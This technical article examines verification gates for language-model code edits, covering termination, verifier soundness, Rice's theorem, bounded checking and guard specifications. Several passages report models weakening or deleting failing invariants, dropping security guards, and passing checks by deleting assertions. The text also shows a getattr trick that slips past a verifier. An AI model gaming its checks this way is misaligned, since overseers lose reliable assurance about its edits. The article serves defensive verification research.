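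A fixed limit on the size of counterexamples can prevent the loop from identifying the correct program. Consider a filter that should accept either every input or every input except one. Examples of acceptable inputs cannot distinguish these cases, because an input that has not yet appeared may be forbidden or may appear later. If there is a forbidden input, an unrestricted verifier can return it as a counterexample to the program that accepts everything. A size-limited verifier never returns it if it is above the limit.

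The last row models testers who run a system only for as long as its longest known correct run. In the length check, such a verifier could never refute 31, because every input that 31 wrongly accepts is longer than every correct one. But Jha and Seshia find that this restriction can also help when the generator has finite memory. The verifier's answers depend on the inputs seen so far, so the generator can use those answers to recover examples it no longer stores.

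The proofs for the losses in the last two rows are weaker than those for the other results. They use classes of programs with a single cut-off, where the largest or smallest correct input eventually reveals the cut-off without any counterexamples. The filter example fills this gap for fixed size limits, but the comparison for the last row is less certain.

### Three recipes for convergence

*Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis* (Löding, Madhusudan and Neider, 2015) gives conditions under which the loop reaches a correct program in finite time. The generator must be consistent, meaning that each proposal fits all the feedback so far. The verifier must refute every wrong proposal and be honest, meaning that its feedback never rules out a correct program.

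It is harder for a verifier to be honest when many programs are correct. One example is the search for a loop invariant, a condition that stays true each time a program goes round a loop. Suppose a proposed invariant includes state x but excludes state y, and one pass through the loop leads from x to y. The proposal is wrong, but it could be fixed by excluding x or by including y. Requiring one particular fix might rule out a valid invariant. An honest verifier instead returns the pair, with the requirement that any invariant containing x also contain y.

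The simplest recipe is a finite class, for the reason already given. Any consistent generator then finds a correct program or exhausts the candidates.

For infinite classes, the generator can follow a version of Occam's razor. It ranks the candidates so that each has only finitely many others at or below its rank, and always proposes one of the lowest-ranked candidates consistent with the counterexamples so far. If the class contains a correct program and the verifier returns only valid counterexamples, that program is never ruled out. The generator therefore never proposes a candidate ranked higher than that program, and makes only finitely many proposals before reaching a correct one.

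The ranking matters even when a solution exists. Suppose the length check may use any limit or none, and having no limit is correct. A generator that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on before considering "no limit" will receive counterexamples forever. The search succeeds if only finitely many candidates come before "no limit" in the list. But no ranking helps if the class has no solution, as with the alternating digits. Someone who stops a search after an hour can't tell whether it was close to an answer or whether no answer exists.

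The third recipe uses the content of the counterexamples. Suppose the candidates are ranges of permitted lengths, with or without an upper limit. The generator first proposes the empty range, and the verifier must return a length that belongs in every correct range, say 7. The generator then always proposes the widest range consistent with the counterexamples so far. It proposes every length, and the verifier returns 20 as a length to exclude. It proposes lengths up to 19 and gets back 17, then proposes lengths up to 16, which is correct. The loop must end because a range that must contain 7 can shrink only finitely many times.

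Löding and colleagues knew of no existing synthesis tool that used this method, and they extended it to ranges in several dimensions. Unlike the other two recipes, the method needs more than yes-or-no answers from the verifier.

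## Which guarantees survive when a language model proposes the edits?

When a language model proposes the edits, a sound verifier still ensures that every accepted program satisfies the stated property. But the loop is no longer guaranteed to end, because a model can keep proposing programs that earlier counterexamples have refuted. A limit on attempts makes the loop stop, but possibly before it finds an acceptable edit.

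### Why acceptance does not depend on the model

The guarantee for accepted programs comes from the verifier alone, so replacing the SAT solver with a language model does not affect it. Jha and Seshia's framework already allows a generator that chooses its next candidate nondeterministically.

In *Large Lemma Miners*, Peled, Kroening and colleagues (2026) show that a verifier can prevent a language model's mistakes from producing a false proof. They asked six models for lemmas, auxiliary facts that help to prove a property of a hardware design by induction. In the runs with feedback, GPT-5 proposed 8,090 lemmas, but only 5,976 held for the first 30 steps of the design's operation. The checker accepts a set of lemmas only after proving that they and the property together hold in every reachable state.

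ConVer, a tool for verifying C programs, divides the work in the same way. A language model writes a contract for each function, consisting of a precondition, a postcondition and a list of what the function may change. A model checker, which searches a program's possible executions for violations, then tests whether each function meets its contract and whether the contracts together imply the property being verified for the whole program. Pirzada, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CONVER* that soundness depends only on the model checker.

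The guarantee survives only if the model cannot change the property being checked. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, built LORIS, a tool in which a model proposes loop invariants for C programs. When an invariant failed its check, the model sometimes weakened or deleted it. This could not get a bad proof accepted, because the program's final assertion stayed fixed and the remaining invariants did not imply it. If the model could also edit the assertion, it could pass by deleting it. A gate for code edits must therefore prevent the model from changing the specification or the verifier's settings.

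### Why the loop may not end

The classical termination proof assumes that each counterexample permanently eliminates at least one candidate, but language models often fail to eliminate those candidates. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) asked models to infer regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of strings) from examples. The models sometimes returned patterns that contradicted examples already in the prompt. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports a more extreme case, from a loop that turns ordinary-language descriptions into formal system models. When an error persisted over several rounds, the model had usually not changed the flagged code at all.

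A model's context is also a finite memory, so a long edit chain may produce more counterexamples than fit into it. Adding text can make results worse well before the context is full. When Peled and colleagues included counterexamples in their feedback, the models did worse, possibly because the messages became much longer.

The proof of termination also assumes that the problem stays fixed. In an edit chain, each new task changes what the program should do, which can make old counterexamples wrong. Suppose an early version of the download function returned a file from /srv/shared, and the gate stored that request as a counterexample. If a later task makes /srv/shared a second permitted folder, a gate that still replays the old counterexample will reject every correct edit. But a request for /etc/passwd remains a useful test as long as that file is off limits.

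### Filters, budgets and falling back

Ordinary software around the model can restore part of the guarantee the SAT solver provided. Liu and colleagues test each candidate on the stored counterexamples before submitting it to the verifier, and return any failures to the model. If such a filter is strict, no refuted candidate reaches the verifier twice, so the classical limit on rounds applies to the verifier's rejections. The model can still fail the filter any number of times. Their filter is not strict, because after a fixed number of retries it passes on the best candidate so far, even if that candidate contradicts some examples.

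A strict filter can also discard valid repairs. *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) repaired proofs about Rust programs by having a model write queries for a solver, which searched for variable values that broke the failing proof step. In a test on 187 nearly correct proofs, 64% of the repairs that ruled out at least one counterexample passed verification, compared with 39% of those that ruled out none. A strict filter would have discarded that 39%, so ExVerus uses the number of counterexamples a repair rules out only to rank candidates.

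A loop can also detect repeated proposals and change its approach. Comparing the proposals' text catches only exact repeats, since renaming a variable makes the same faulty program look new. ConVer instead changes its approach when its contracts stop improving. It removes parts of the postconditions until the function passes, then moves to a second stage that gives the model all the examples collected so far.

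Only a limit on the number of rounds guarantees that the loop stops. ConVer allows five rounds in each of its two stages, after which Pirzada and colleagues call the result inconclusive. That label is right because running out of attempts does not reveal a flaw, but their pseudocode returns only "verified" or "falsified".

The verifier also needs a time limit, and the gate has to reject any edit whose check exceeds it, which can cause false alarms. For one hardware design, models found valid lemmas that Peled and colleagues' checker could not confirm within their two-minute limit, although a commercial tool could.

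If each step in an edit chain has a budget and a time limit, and keeps the old version when it fails, then every step ends and every version has the property as long as P0 had it. But the requested edit may never be made, which matters most when that edit was a security fix.

### The 4/δ theorem

In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) try to predict how many attempts a loop will need. Their loop has four stages: generating code, compiling it, finding loop invariants and proving the property with a solver. Each attempt passes the current stage with probability δ. After a failure, the loop retries that stage and keeps its earlier progress.

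Let m be the expected number of attempts at one stage. The loop always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − δ it is then back where it started. So

m = 1 + (1 − δ)m, which gives m = 1/δ.

Four stages take 4/δ attempts on average, which is 8 when δ = 0.5 and about 13 when δ = 0.3. The probability of failing a stage k times in a row is (1 − δ)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows, so the loop finishes with probability 1.

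The calculation is correct under its assumptions. Dantas and colleagues also call 4/δ a worst-case ceiling, but it is only the average number of attempts. The loop finishes after four successes. With δ = 0.5, the average is eight attempts, but 36% of runs (93 in 256) need more than eight. A team that wanted 99% of runs to finish would have to allow 17 attempts.

The paper's formula for long runs is too optimistic. For δ = 0.5, it implies that at most about one run in 8,000 needs more than 16 attempts, but the correct figure is about one in 100. The paper's second formula for the average, 4/δ − 3, cannot be right, because with δ = 1 it predicts that the loop will pass four stages in a single attempt.

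Dantas and colleagues report that more than 90,000 trials confirmed the theorem, but these trials did not test its assumptions. For each of nine values of δ, a program drew 10,000 sets of four random numbers from the distributions the theorem assumes and summed each set. This took about a tenth of a second and involved no language model or verifier. The averages matched 4/δ because the simulation built in the theorem's assumptions. Dantas and colleagues leave tests with real models to future work.

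The assumption that δ is above zero for every task is doubtful. The paper supports its choice of values with published success rates between 0.36 and 0.88, but these are averages over many tasks. A model that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest, however many attempts it makes, still averages 0.5. In the hardware experiments, all six models failed the same 11 of 109 tasks in every setup.

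Success rates also tend to fall over repeated attempts. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) found that the benefit of each further attempt decayed exponentially, and that a GPT-4 model gained almost nothing by the third. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) describes a debugger that ran for up to 20 attempts but improved little after the fifth. Those results come from older models, but when Peled and colleagues gave newer ones two hours and no limit on rounds, all of them stopped solving further tasks after about ten rounds. Some of this decline must come from selection, because the easier problems get solved first, but a constant δ does not fit the data whatever the cause.

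A falling success rate can defeat the guarantee even if it never reaches zero. Suppose the chance of passing a stage starts at 1/2 and halves after each failure. The probability of never passing is then

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)... ≈ 0.29.

With four such stages, about 74% of runs would never finish.

The theorem also assumes that the loop never repeats a stage it has passed. In practice, a failed proof may require new code, which then has to compile again. If every failure sent the loop back to the start, it would have to pass all four stages in a row, and the average number of attempts at δ = 0.5 would rise from 8 to 30.

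Even a run that passes all four stages proves only the stated property, not that this property covers the defences that matter.

### How much do counterexamples help a model?

Counterexamples can help a lot when they are exact and the task is narrow. Liu and colleagues' system raised success on the hardest regular expressions in two collections, from 3.2% with ordinary prompting to 38.1% in one and from 38.9% to 74.1% in the other. The system also asked models to reflect on earlier failures and to prefer simpler patterns, so counterexamples do not account for the whole gain. Its verifier could also compare each candidate with the correct answer, which is rarely possible for ordinary code. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) reports that a counterexample-driven loop reduced the number of candidates the model had to generate.

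The ExVerus experiments are closer to everyday programming. The table gives the percentage of proof tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed with three kinds of help. The setup in the middle column adds counterexamples, but without checking that they are genuine or using specialised repair strategies.

| Benchmark | Error messages | Counterexamples added | Full ExVerus |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerusBench | 83.6 | 84.9 | 88.4 |
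| DafnyBench | 95.5 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| LeetCode | 25.0 | 21.4 | 28.6 |
| HumanEval | 29.4 | 29.4 | 41.2 |

For this model, counterexamples alone made little difference, and most of the improvement came from the checks and repair strategies around them. The differences on LeetCode amount to one or two of the benchmark's 28 tasks. Counterexamples alone helped DeepSeek-V3.1 more, raising its DafnyBench score from 73.1% to 88.1%. In the test on 187 nearly correct proofs, ExVerus repaired slightly more with ten counterexamples (106) than with one (100).

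Yang and colleagues emphasise a larger advantage, 38% more tasks solved than by an earlier tool, AutoVerus. But AutoVerus was designed for an older version of the verifier and performs worse on the current one, so the comparison with plain error messages is fairer.

ConVer's results are weaker still. The tool sorts counterexamples into situations that a contract must include or exclude, and shows these to the model. On 45 small programs, this feedback raised the number verified from 41 to 43 with GPT-OSS 120b and from 39 to 40 with Qwen3.5-Plus, but lowered it from 39 to 37 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Differences this small may be due to chance. Pirzada and colleagues attribute the loss to Haiku writing more contracts with syntax errors, because ConVer stored the resulting error messages as if they were real counterexamples. Feedback also had little room to help, since 40 of the 43 programs verified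 with GPT-OSS needed only one round.

Feedback on a language model's reasoning may be more useful to it than a concrete failing input. LORIS prompts the model to explain why its invariants should work, translates the explanation into small logical steps and checks each step with a solver. In one example, the explanation relied on a loop counter j being equal to m + 1 when the loop ended, but the model had established only that j would be greater than m. After LORIS flagged this step, the model added the missing upper limit on j. With GPT-4.1, LORIS succeeded in 93.1% of runs on 460 programs, while two tools that feed back counterexamples reached 84.6% and 84.9%. The tools differ in other ways too, so the type of feedback may not explain the whole gap.

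Averaged over five models, only 72.9% of the revisions in LORIS brought the invariants closer to a correct answer. Li and colleagues also found errors in the feedback, with 18 mistakes in the 108 translated steps they inspected by hand. Such mistakes can waste rounds, but they cannot make LORIS accept a false proof, because a separate verifier checks the final invariants.

For a security gate, how a model responds to feedback matters as much as whether it eventually succeeds. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found that most models regenerated code instead of making precise corrections, even when they could see the failing tests. A regenerated function may handle the reported input correctly but drop an unrelated guard, and the gate will catch this only if the specification covers that guard.

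### Reporting safety and progress separately

A gate that rejects every edit preserves the property but is useless. A less strict gate can still reject too many edits on some kinds of code. ConVer verified 37 to 43 of the 45 small programs, depending on the model, but only two or three of six programs from a parser for X.509 certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. Its guarantee for accepted programs was the same in both cases. Used as a gate, it might accept most edits in one project and block at least half in another, with no difference in how well it protects the two projects.

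An evaluation of a gate should report the property that every accepted version satisfies, including any limits on the inputs checked. It should also measure progress by reporting the share of requested edits that the gate accepted within its budget and the number of attempts they took. Inconclusive runs count against progress, but they are not evidence that the rejected edits were unsafe.

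## How complete must the verifier be?

To preserve a stated property through every edit, a verifier must be sound, meaning that it never accepts a program that violates the property. It need not be complete, so it may reject any number of programs that satisfy the property. Incompleteness only reduces the number of useful edits that get through. This matters because no verifier that always halts can be both sound and complete for every program.

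### One miss is enough

Let φ be the property, and let R be the set of all programs the generator could propose, starting from P₀, in any number of edits. If P₀ satisfies φ and the verifier never accepts a program in R that violates φ, then every version Pₙ satisfies φ.

The proof is by induction. If Pₙ satisfies φ, the next version is either Pₙ or a candidate that the verifier accepted, which satisfies φ because the verifier never misses on R. False alarms cannot invalidate the proof, since they only leave Pₙ in place.

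The proof fails if R contains even one violating program that the verifier accepts, because some chain of edits leads to it. It is hard to show that a language model will avoid that program, since the model samples its output and almost any program has some chance of appearing. The risk also grows with the number of edits. If each edit has an independent 0.1% chance of introducing a violation that the verifier accepts, the chance of at least one such violation in 1,000 edits is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

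Retries make this worse. Suppose 10% of a model's proposals are secure and pass the gate, 1% are insecure and pass, and the gate rejects the rest. A model that retries until something passes ends up with an insecure edit one time in 11. If the gate raises more false alarms, so that only 5% of proposals are secure and pass, the figure rises to one in six. So false alarms can weaken security unless the verifier catches every insecure edit.

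### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no procedure can decide a non-trivial property of what programs do. "Non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others lack it. "Decide" means that the procedure halts with the right answer for every program.

The download function shows why. Take any program a and any input i, and consider this version:

```python
def download(name):
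    simulate(a, i)                    # may run for ever
    return open(name, "rb").read()
```

If a halts on i, the function then opens whatever file the user names, including /etc/passwd, so it violates the property. If a runs forever, the function never returns anything, so it satisfies the property. A verifier that always halted and made no mistakes would accept this function exactly when a runs forever, so it would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can do. The same construction works for other non-trivial properties, with a suitable program in place of the last line.

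*Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2018) adapts the theorem to verifiers that return either "true" or "don't know". These verifiers always halt, prove at least one claim about each program, and, when they prove a claim, also prove every weaker one. A sound verifier of this kind can be complete only if each claim it handles is true of all programs or of none.

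The theorem still allows a verifier to be exact on the programs in one project. Engineers can also remove any single false alarm by proving the program safe by hand and adding it to a list of exceptions. Cousot and colleagues use this method to show that no sound verifier is the best possible, since a longer list would always improve it.

Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to properties of program text. A tool can easily decide whether the source file still contains guard B, but a later edit might leave that line in place and make it unreachable.

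### Accepting false alarms

Type systems, deductive proof and abstract interpretation are designed to be sound, and as a result they reject some safe programs. A type checker may reject a program because of an error in a branch that never runs. A deductive verifier rejects any function that it can't prove meets its contract. Abstract interpretation runs a program on descriptions of sets of values, such as ranges, instead of on the values themselves.

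*A Correctness and Incorrectness Program Logic* (Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the loss of precision with a function that returns the absolute value of x. If x is either −7 or 7, the result is always 7. An analysis that uses ranges stores the two inputs as "−7 to 7", which includes 0, and concludes that the result lies between 0 and 7. If the program needs a result above 0, perhaps to use as a divisor, the analysis raises a false alarm.

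Such an analysis can also reject an edit that leaves a program's behaviour unchanged. *Analyzing Program Analyses* (Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato, 2015) gives an example with y = 2 and z = 3, where x can be computed as y × z or as the equal formula y × (z − 1) + y. An analysis that tracks only signs can prove that the first formula is positive. If it evaluates the second formula one operation at a time, it loses the sign at z − 1, because a positive number minus 1 might be zero. It could therefore reject a language model's edit that replaced the first formula with the second.

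Monniaux (2022), in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View*, describes a counter that starts at 0, sometimes goes up by one, and returns to 0 after 42. A textbook range analysis replaces a growing upper limit with infinity, a step called widening, so that the analysis finishes. It then cannot prove that the counter stays below 1,000. If the counter may start anywhere from 0 to 42, the analysis succeeds, because that range does not grow. An edit that narrows the starting range to a single value can therefore cause a false alarm about a property the analysis had proved before.

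The search method caused this failure, since the range 0 to 42 would have been enough to prove the claim. *The Program Logic of Abstract Interpretation* (2026) gives proof rules that are complete relative to the chosen descriptions, but an automatic analysis may not find a proof that exists.

### When does an analysis raise no false alarms?

Let S be a set of inputs, f(S) the set of results the program produces from them, and α(S) the analysis's description of a set, such as the smallest range that contains it. Let f♯ be the analysis's version of f, which works on descriptions. The analysis is complete for the program when

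α(f(S)) = f♯(α(S)) for every S.

An analysis is complete for a program if analysing a description of the inputs gives the same answer as running the program and describing the results. In the absolute-value example, the analysis gives "0 to 7" but running the program gives "7 to 7", so the analysis is incomplete. Giacobazzi and colleagues show that if an analysis is complete for a program and can express the required property exactly, every alarm is real. Ranges, for example, can express "above 0" but not "any number except 0".

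They also prove that every abstraction is incomplete for infinitely many programs, except one that keeps every detail and one that discards everything. For any other abstraction, no procedure can list exactly the programs for which it is complete, or exactly those for which it is incomplete. A team therefore has no general way to calculate in advance whether its gate will raise false alarms.

Proof rules can still establish completeness for some programs. Giacobazzi and colleagues trace the loss of precision to assignments and to tests such as x > 0, and show that merging the results of two branches does not add to it. They suggest using completeness proofs to rank alarms by how likely they are to be real.

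*A Logic for Locally Complete Abstract Interpretations* (2021), by Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues, introduced a weaker requirement called local completeness, under which the equation above has to hold only for one chosen set of inputs. For example, the range analysis of the absolute-value function meets this requirement when all the inputs have the same sign.

The resulting logic suits a counterexample-guided loop well. A proof in the logic produces a set of results that the program can reach, and this set has the same description as the set of all its results. If the description satisfies the property, the program is correct on the chosen inputs. If it does not, the set contains a real violation, provided that the analysis can express the property exactly. But the proof succeeds only if the analysis is locally complete at each step. *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation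 (Extended Version)* (2025) discusses pairing the logic with methods that repair the abstraction, to separate real counterexamples from spurious ones.

Even local completeness is undecidable in general. Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026) prove this in *Elusive but Coverable* for any non-empty set of inputs that the abstraction cannot describe exactly, unless the abstraction discards all information. No procedure can list all the locally complete programs or all the locally incomplete ones.

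They do find a way to transform any program into a locally complete one. The transformation preserves the program's behaviour on the chosen inputs. The abstraction may include other inputs too, just as representing the inputs 0 and 10 by the range "0 to 10" also includes 7. For these added inputs, the new program returns a result only if it fits the abstract description of the results for the chosen inputs, and otherwise runs for ever. In one example, a program returns 100 for the input 7 and never returns for any other input. The transformed program never returns at all. Programs that were already locally complete keep their behaviour, but others may lose results that users need, so a gate could not apply the transformation without checking for such losses.

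### Making the generator supply a proof

In the 1990s, George Necula developed proof-carrying code as a way to run programs from untrusted senders. The recipient publishes a safety policy, and the sender attaches a proof that the program obeys it. The recipient uses the code to work out what must be proved, then checks the sender's proof with a small program. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, either the check fails or the code still obeys the policy.

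A gate can likewise require a language model to supply a proof with every edit. Checking a finished proof always ends, and a sound checker accepts no invalid proof. The hard part is then finding the proof, and the gate rejects a safe edit if the model cannot find one. The proof must also apply to the new version of the code, so a small edit may require extensive repairs to the old proof.

Cousot and colleagues give a reason to divide the work this way. They prove that when there are infinitely many possible claims, checking a claim can be easier than finding the strongest true one. For example, a verifier can check whether a program halts within n steps on input 0 by running it for n steps. Finding the smallest such n for every program, or reporting that there is none, would solve the halting problem. A gate that checks claims supplied by a model avoids this harder task.

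### Checking up to a bound

Bounded model checking examines all of a program's runs up to a fixed number of loop iterations. The following function copies n bytes into an eight-byte buffer:

```c
void copy(const char *in, int n) {
    char buf[8];
    if (n > 8) return;               // guard
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        buf[i] = in[i];
    /* use buf */
}
```

Suppose a language model deletes the guard. The first eight iterations still write to buf[0] through buf[7], but the ninth writes to buf[8], past the end of the buffer. A checker with a bound of 8 finds no violation in either version, so the gate accepts the deletion. With a bound of 9, the checker would return n = 9 as a counterexample.

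Many bounded checkers can also test whether any run continues past the bound. With the guard in place, no run does, so acceptance covers every value of n. Without the guard, the test fails, and the gate can reject the edit even though the checker has not found the overflow. Dantas and colleagues' convergence theorem similarly applies only if the program terminates and the checker covers all reachable states.

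Sometimes checking up to a small bound is enough to prove safety for all inputs. Such a bound is called a completeness threshold, an idea that *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) credits to Kroening and Strichman. For systems with finitely many states, researchers can derive thresholds from features such as the length of the longest path that never revisits a state. Programs that handle arbitrarily large data may have no such longest path.

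Reinhard, Fasse and Jacobs (2023), in *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety*, extend the idea to these programs. If X is the set of all possible values of an input, a subset Q is a threshold when

(the program is safe for every x in Q) ⇒ (the program is safe for every x in X).

Their example sorts an array and then reads one element. They first remove code that does not depend on the array's size, then work out which sizes would expose each possible out-of-bounds access. With one choice of constants, checking arrays of size 2 proves memory safety for every size.

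If the program also handles a list, the guarantee for the whole program is still limited by the list lengths checked. But fixing the array size frees up computing time. Reinhard and colleagues suggest that a checker that could handle arrays and lists of up to 10 elements might reach lists of 15 in about the same time. The 2024 work establishes the reduction only for certain programs that traverse arrays and leave the memory layout unchanged, so the method does not yet cover ordinary code in general.

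A gate also has to recompute the threshold after each edit. In the copy function without its guard, testing n = 9 is enough to reveal the overflow. If a later edit added a guard that rejected only n = 9, the function would pass that test but still overflow at n = 10.

### Restricting what the generator may write

Rice's theorem applies to general-purpose languages, but a verifier can be exact for a narrower one. Some access-control policy languages are simple enough to verify exactly.

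An analysis can also be exact for a simplified model of a program. Monniaux describes one for processor caches, which hold recently used data and discard the least recently used block when full. To predict whether block a is still in the cache, the analysis needs only the set of blocks the program has used since it last used a. It can ignore their order and contents without losing precision.

The result is exact for the model but not for the program. Suppose a program tests the same flag twice, and each time reads block a if the flag is set and block b otherwise. Real runs read a twice or b twice. The model does not track the flag's value, so it also includes runs that read a and then b. The analysis may therefore predict a slow memory access that never happens.

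A gate can also restrict the edits instead of the language. It might forbid changes to the download function and require all other code to read files through it. This makes R smaller, so the verifier has to be sound only on programs that follow these rules. The gate must still enforce them reliably, which is difficult in a language as flexible as Python.

### What "accepted" means

The table compares the main kinds of verifier. The third column gives the ways a program that violates the stated property could still pass.

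| Verifier | What "accepted" means | Sources of misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type checker or abstract interpreter | The property holds on every run in the tool's model of the language | Language features outside the model; bugs in the tool | Often many |
| Deductive verifier | The code meets its contracts, and these imply the property | False assumptions; bugs in the tool | When it finds no proof |
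| Checker for proof-carrying code | The attached proof establishes the property for this code | Errors in the logic or the checker | When the generator supplies no valid proof |
| Bounded model checker | No run within the bound violates the property | Longer runs or larger inputs | Few, if the model is accurate |
| Bounded model checker with a valid threshold | The property holds for every value of the input that the threshold covers | A wrong threshold; other inputs that remain bounded | Few, if the model is accurate |
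| Exact procedure for a restricted language | The property holds | A mismatch between the formal language and the running system | None within the language |
| Tests | The program passed on the inputs tried | All other inputs | Few, if the expected results are right |
| Static scanner | No rule produced a finding | Flaws that no rule covers | Often many |
| Review by a language model | The model reported no violation | Anything the model overlooks | Varies |

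Only some of these verifiers can support the induction argument. Tests, scanners and model reviews miss real flaws, so a gate that relies on them may reduce risk but cannot certify the chain of edits. A bounded checker supports the argument only if the property includes the bound, or if the bound is known to suffice for every version.

### Trusting the verifier

Tools that their makers call sound often leave out parts of the language. Common omissions include reflection (which lets a program look up its own functions by name), code that a program builds as text and then runs, and libraries written in another language. Some researchers call such tools "soundy". The omissions are often deliberate, because treating these features cautiously would produce too many false alarms.

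An edit can easily fall into such a gap. Suppose the gate forbids calls to Python's open function outside the download function. The expression getattr(builtins, "op" + "en")(name) calls the same function without containing its name, so a verifier that ignores getattr would accept it. The gate can close this gap by rejecting any edit that uses a feature the verifier does not model. It may then reject some safe edits, but that is a safer error than accepting an unsafe one.

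The verifier may also have bugs. These are easier to find by testing when the analysis is exact, because two correct implementations must give identical results. Monniaux and his collaborators found a subtle bug in the data structure behind their cache analysis by comparing its results with those of a slower model checker. Two approximate analyses can disagree even when both are correct, so a difference between them is weaker evidence of a bug.

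Proof-carrying code reduces the problem by keeping the trusted checker small, however large the proof-searching program is. Researchers have also built analysers with machine-checked soundness proofs, but those proofs still depend on an accurate formal description of the programming language. If the gate checks source code, the guarantee for the running program also depends on the compiler or interpreter.

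## What must the specification say for a deleted check to count as a violation?

Deleting a check violates a specification only if the program can then do something that the specification forbids. For the download function, let φ be the property that no call returns the contents of a file outside the root folder. Deleting guard B violates φ, because a call with the name "/etc/passwd" then returns a file outside the root. Deleting guard A does not violate φ, because guard B still blocks every request for a file outside the root. Without guard A, the function starts serving the harmless file "minutes..txt", but φ permits that.

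Let P∖g be program P with guard g disabled, so that requests g used to reject continue to the next line. A sound verifier must reject the deletion of g if the specification φ(P∖g, x) is false for some input x. If there is no such x, any verifier that rejects the deletion is raising a false alarm.

### Three defences that vanished without a warning

Chen and colleagues describe three edits that weakened a program's defences without triggering any scanner rule. Each needs a different property.

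In one case, a model asked to simplify some code deleted a function called validate_user_input. The program still used parameterised queries, which keep user input separate from the query text, so the property "no input can change the structure of a query" still held. Whether the deletion did any harm depends on what the function checked. If it also made sure that order quantities were positive, the deletion violates the property "every stored quantity is positive", with −5 as a counterexample. If it only filtered out quotation marks to prevent SQL injection, the deletion removed a second defence against an attack that the queries already blocked.

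In another case, a request for better performance led the model to replace a specific error handler with an empty one, so errors disappeared without a trace. The property "every error leaves a log entry" would catch this, provided that the verifier counts the log as output and examines runs in which operations fail. The same edit does more damage when an error is how a guard refuses a request:

```python
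try:
    check_token(token)      # raises an error if the token is invalid
except Exception:
    pass
return download(name)
```

Anyone can now download files with an invalid token, so "no file without a valid token" is enough to make this version a violation.

In the remaining case, the model was asked for an administrator shortcut and added a path that skipped the permission check. The specification could require a successful permission check before every sensitive operation. The shortcut violates this property even if only administrators can reach it. Alternatively, the specification could require that only users with permission can perform the operation, which the shortcut violates only if someone without permission can use it. This second property is closer to what the team cares about, but someone has to define who has permission, including whether administrators may do everything.

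Chen and colleagues had a language model count missing defences. Their count therefore includes both deletions that an attacker could exploit and deletions of redundant defences.

### Are redundant guards worth keeping?

Programmers disagree about this. In the comments on LWN's *Fun with NULL pointers, part 2* (2009), an article about a Linux kernel bug, one reader rejected the argument that, since everyone makes mistakes, programmers should add more checks. The reader wrote that extra checks would make the kernel "slow and fat, with no real improvement in reliability". Guard A partly supports this view because it refuses harmless files and gives maintainers more code to understand.

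Security engineers keep redundant guards because one of them may fail, a practice they call defence in depth. If the verifier is sound and its model of the system is accurate, φ already rules out every escape and a spare guard prevents nothing. The spare guard is useful when either condition does not hold, for example because the verifier has a bug or a library function does not behave as documented.

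A specification can require this protection by demanding that φ hold even when any one guard is disabled:

φ⁺(P): φ(P, x) for every input x, and φ(P∖g, x) for every guard g and every input x.

A counterexample to φ⁺ can be a guard to disable together with an input. The original download function fails this test, because disabling guard B lets "/etc/passwd" through. Guard A was therefore never a full backup. The team could strengthen it to refuse absolute paths as well:

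```python
if os.path.isabs(name) or ".." in name:     # guard A, strengthened
    raise PermissionError
```

On Linux, any name that passes this check stays inside the root, unless a link inside the root leads out of it. If there are no such links, either guard alone is enough and the function satisfies φ⁺. An edit that deletes guard A now breaks the specification, because disabling guard B in the new version exposes "/etc/passwd".

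Disabling a guard completely is the right test when guards only reject requests, because a faulty guard then lets through no more than a missing one would. φ⁺ therefore also covers subtler mistakes. For example, if an edit replaced commonpath with commonprefix in guard B, guard A would still keep users out of the neighbouring folder.

One weakness of this requirement is that it depends on an accurate list of guards. If an edit rewrites guard B in a form that the tool does not recognise as a guard, the tool never disables it, and a later deletion of guard A passes. A second copy of guard B would also satisfy φ⁺, even though a bug in commonpath would defeat both copies. The number of program versions to check also grows quickly with the number of simultaneous failures. For ten guards, the verifier has to check 11 versions to cover any single failure and 56 to cover any two.

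### What compilers have already deleted

Optimising compilers also rewrite code while preserving its meaning, and they sometimes remove its defences. D'Silva, Payer and Song (2015), in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, give the example of a function that reads a password, computes a hash of it and then overwrites the password in memory:

```c
char pwd[64];
fgets(pwd, sizeof(pwd), stdin);
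/* compute a hash of pwd */
memset(pwd, 0, sizeof(pwd));     /* wipe the password */
return hash;
```

Nothing reads `pwd` after the wipe, so the compiler may delete the wipe as useless work. The function still returns the same hash as before for each password, and researchers have formally proved this kind of optimisation correct. But the password stays in memory, where an attacker may find it through a flaw elsewhere in the program.

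D'Silva and colleagues explain that the proofs model the program's state but not the machine's. In the model, a function's local variables disappear when it returns, but on a real machine their contents remain until something overwrites them. The model also leaves out running time. A programmer may make two branches do the same amount of arithmetic so that an attacker cannot tell from the running time which one ran. The compiler can then simplify one branch, which makes the running times differ again.

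Compilers also delete checks that the rules of the language make redundant. In Linux 2.6.30, a function in the tun network driver read data through a pointer before checking whether the pointer was null. The C standard does not define the result of reading through a null pointer, so the compiler could assume the pointer was valid and remove the check. According to CIRCL's public vulnerability record *CVE-2009-1897* (2009), local users could exploit the missing check to gain privileges. The kernel's developers fixed the function and also adopted a compiler option that keeps such checks, to guard against similar mistakes.

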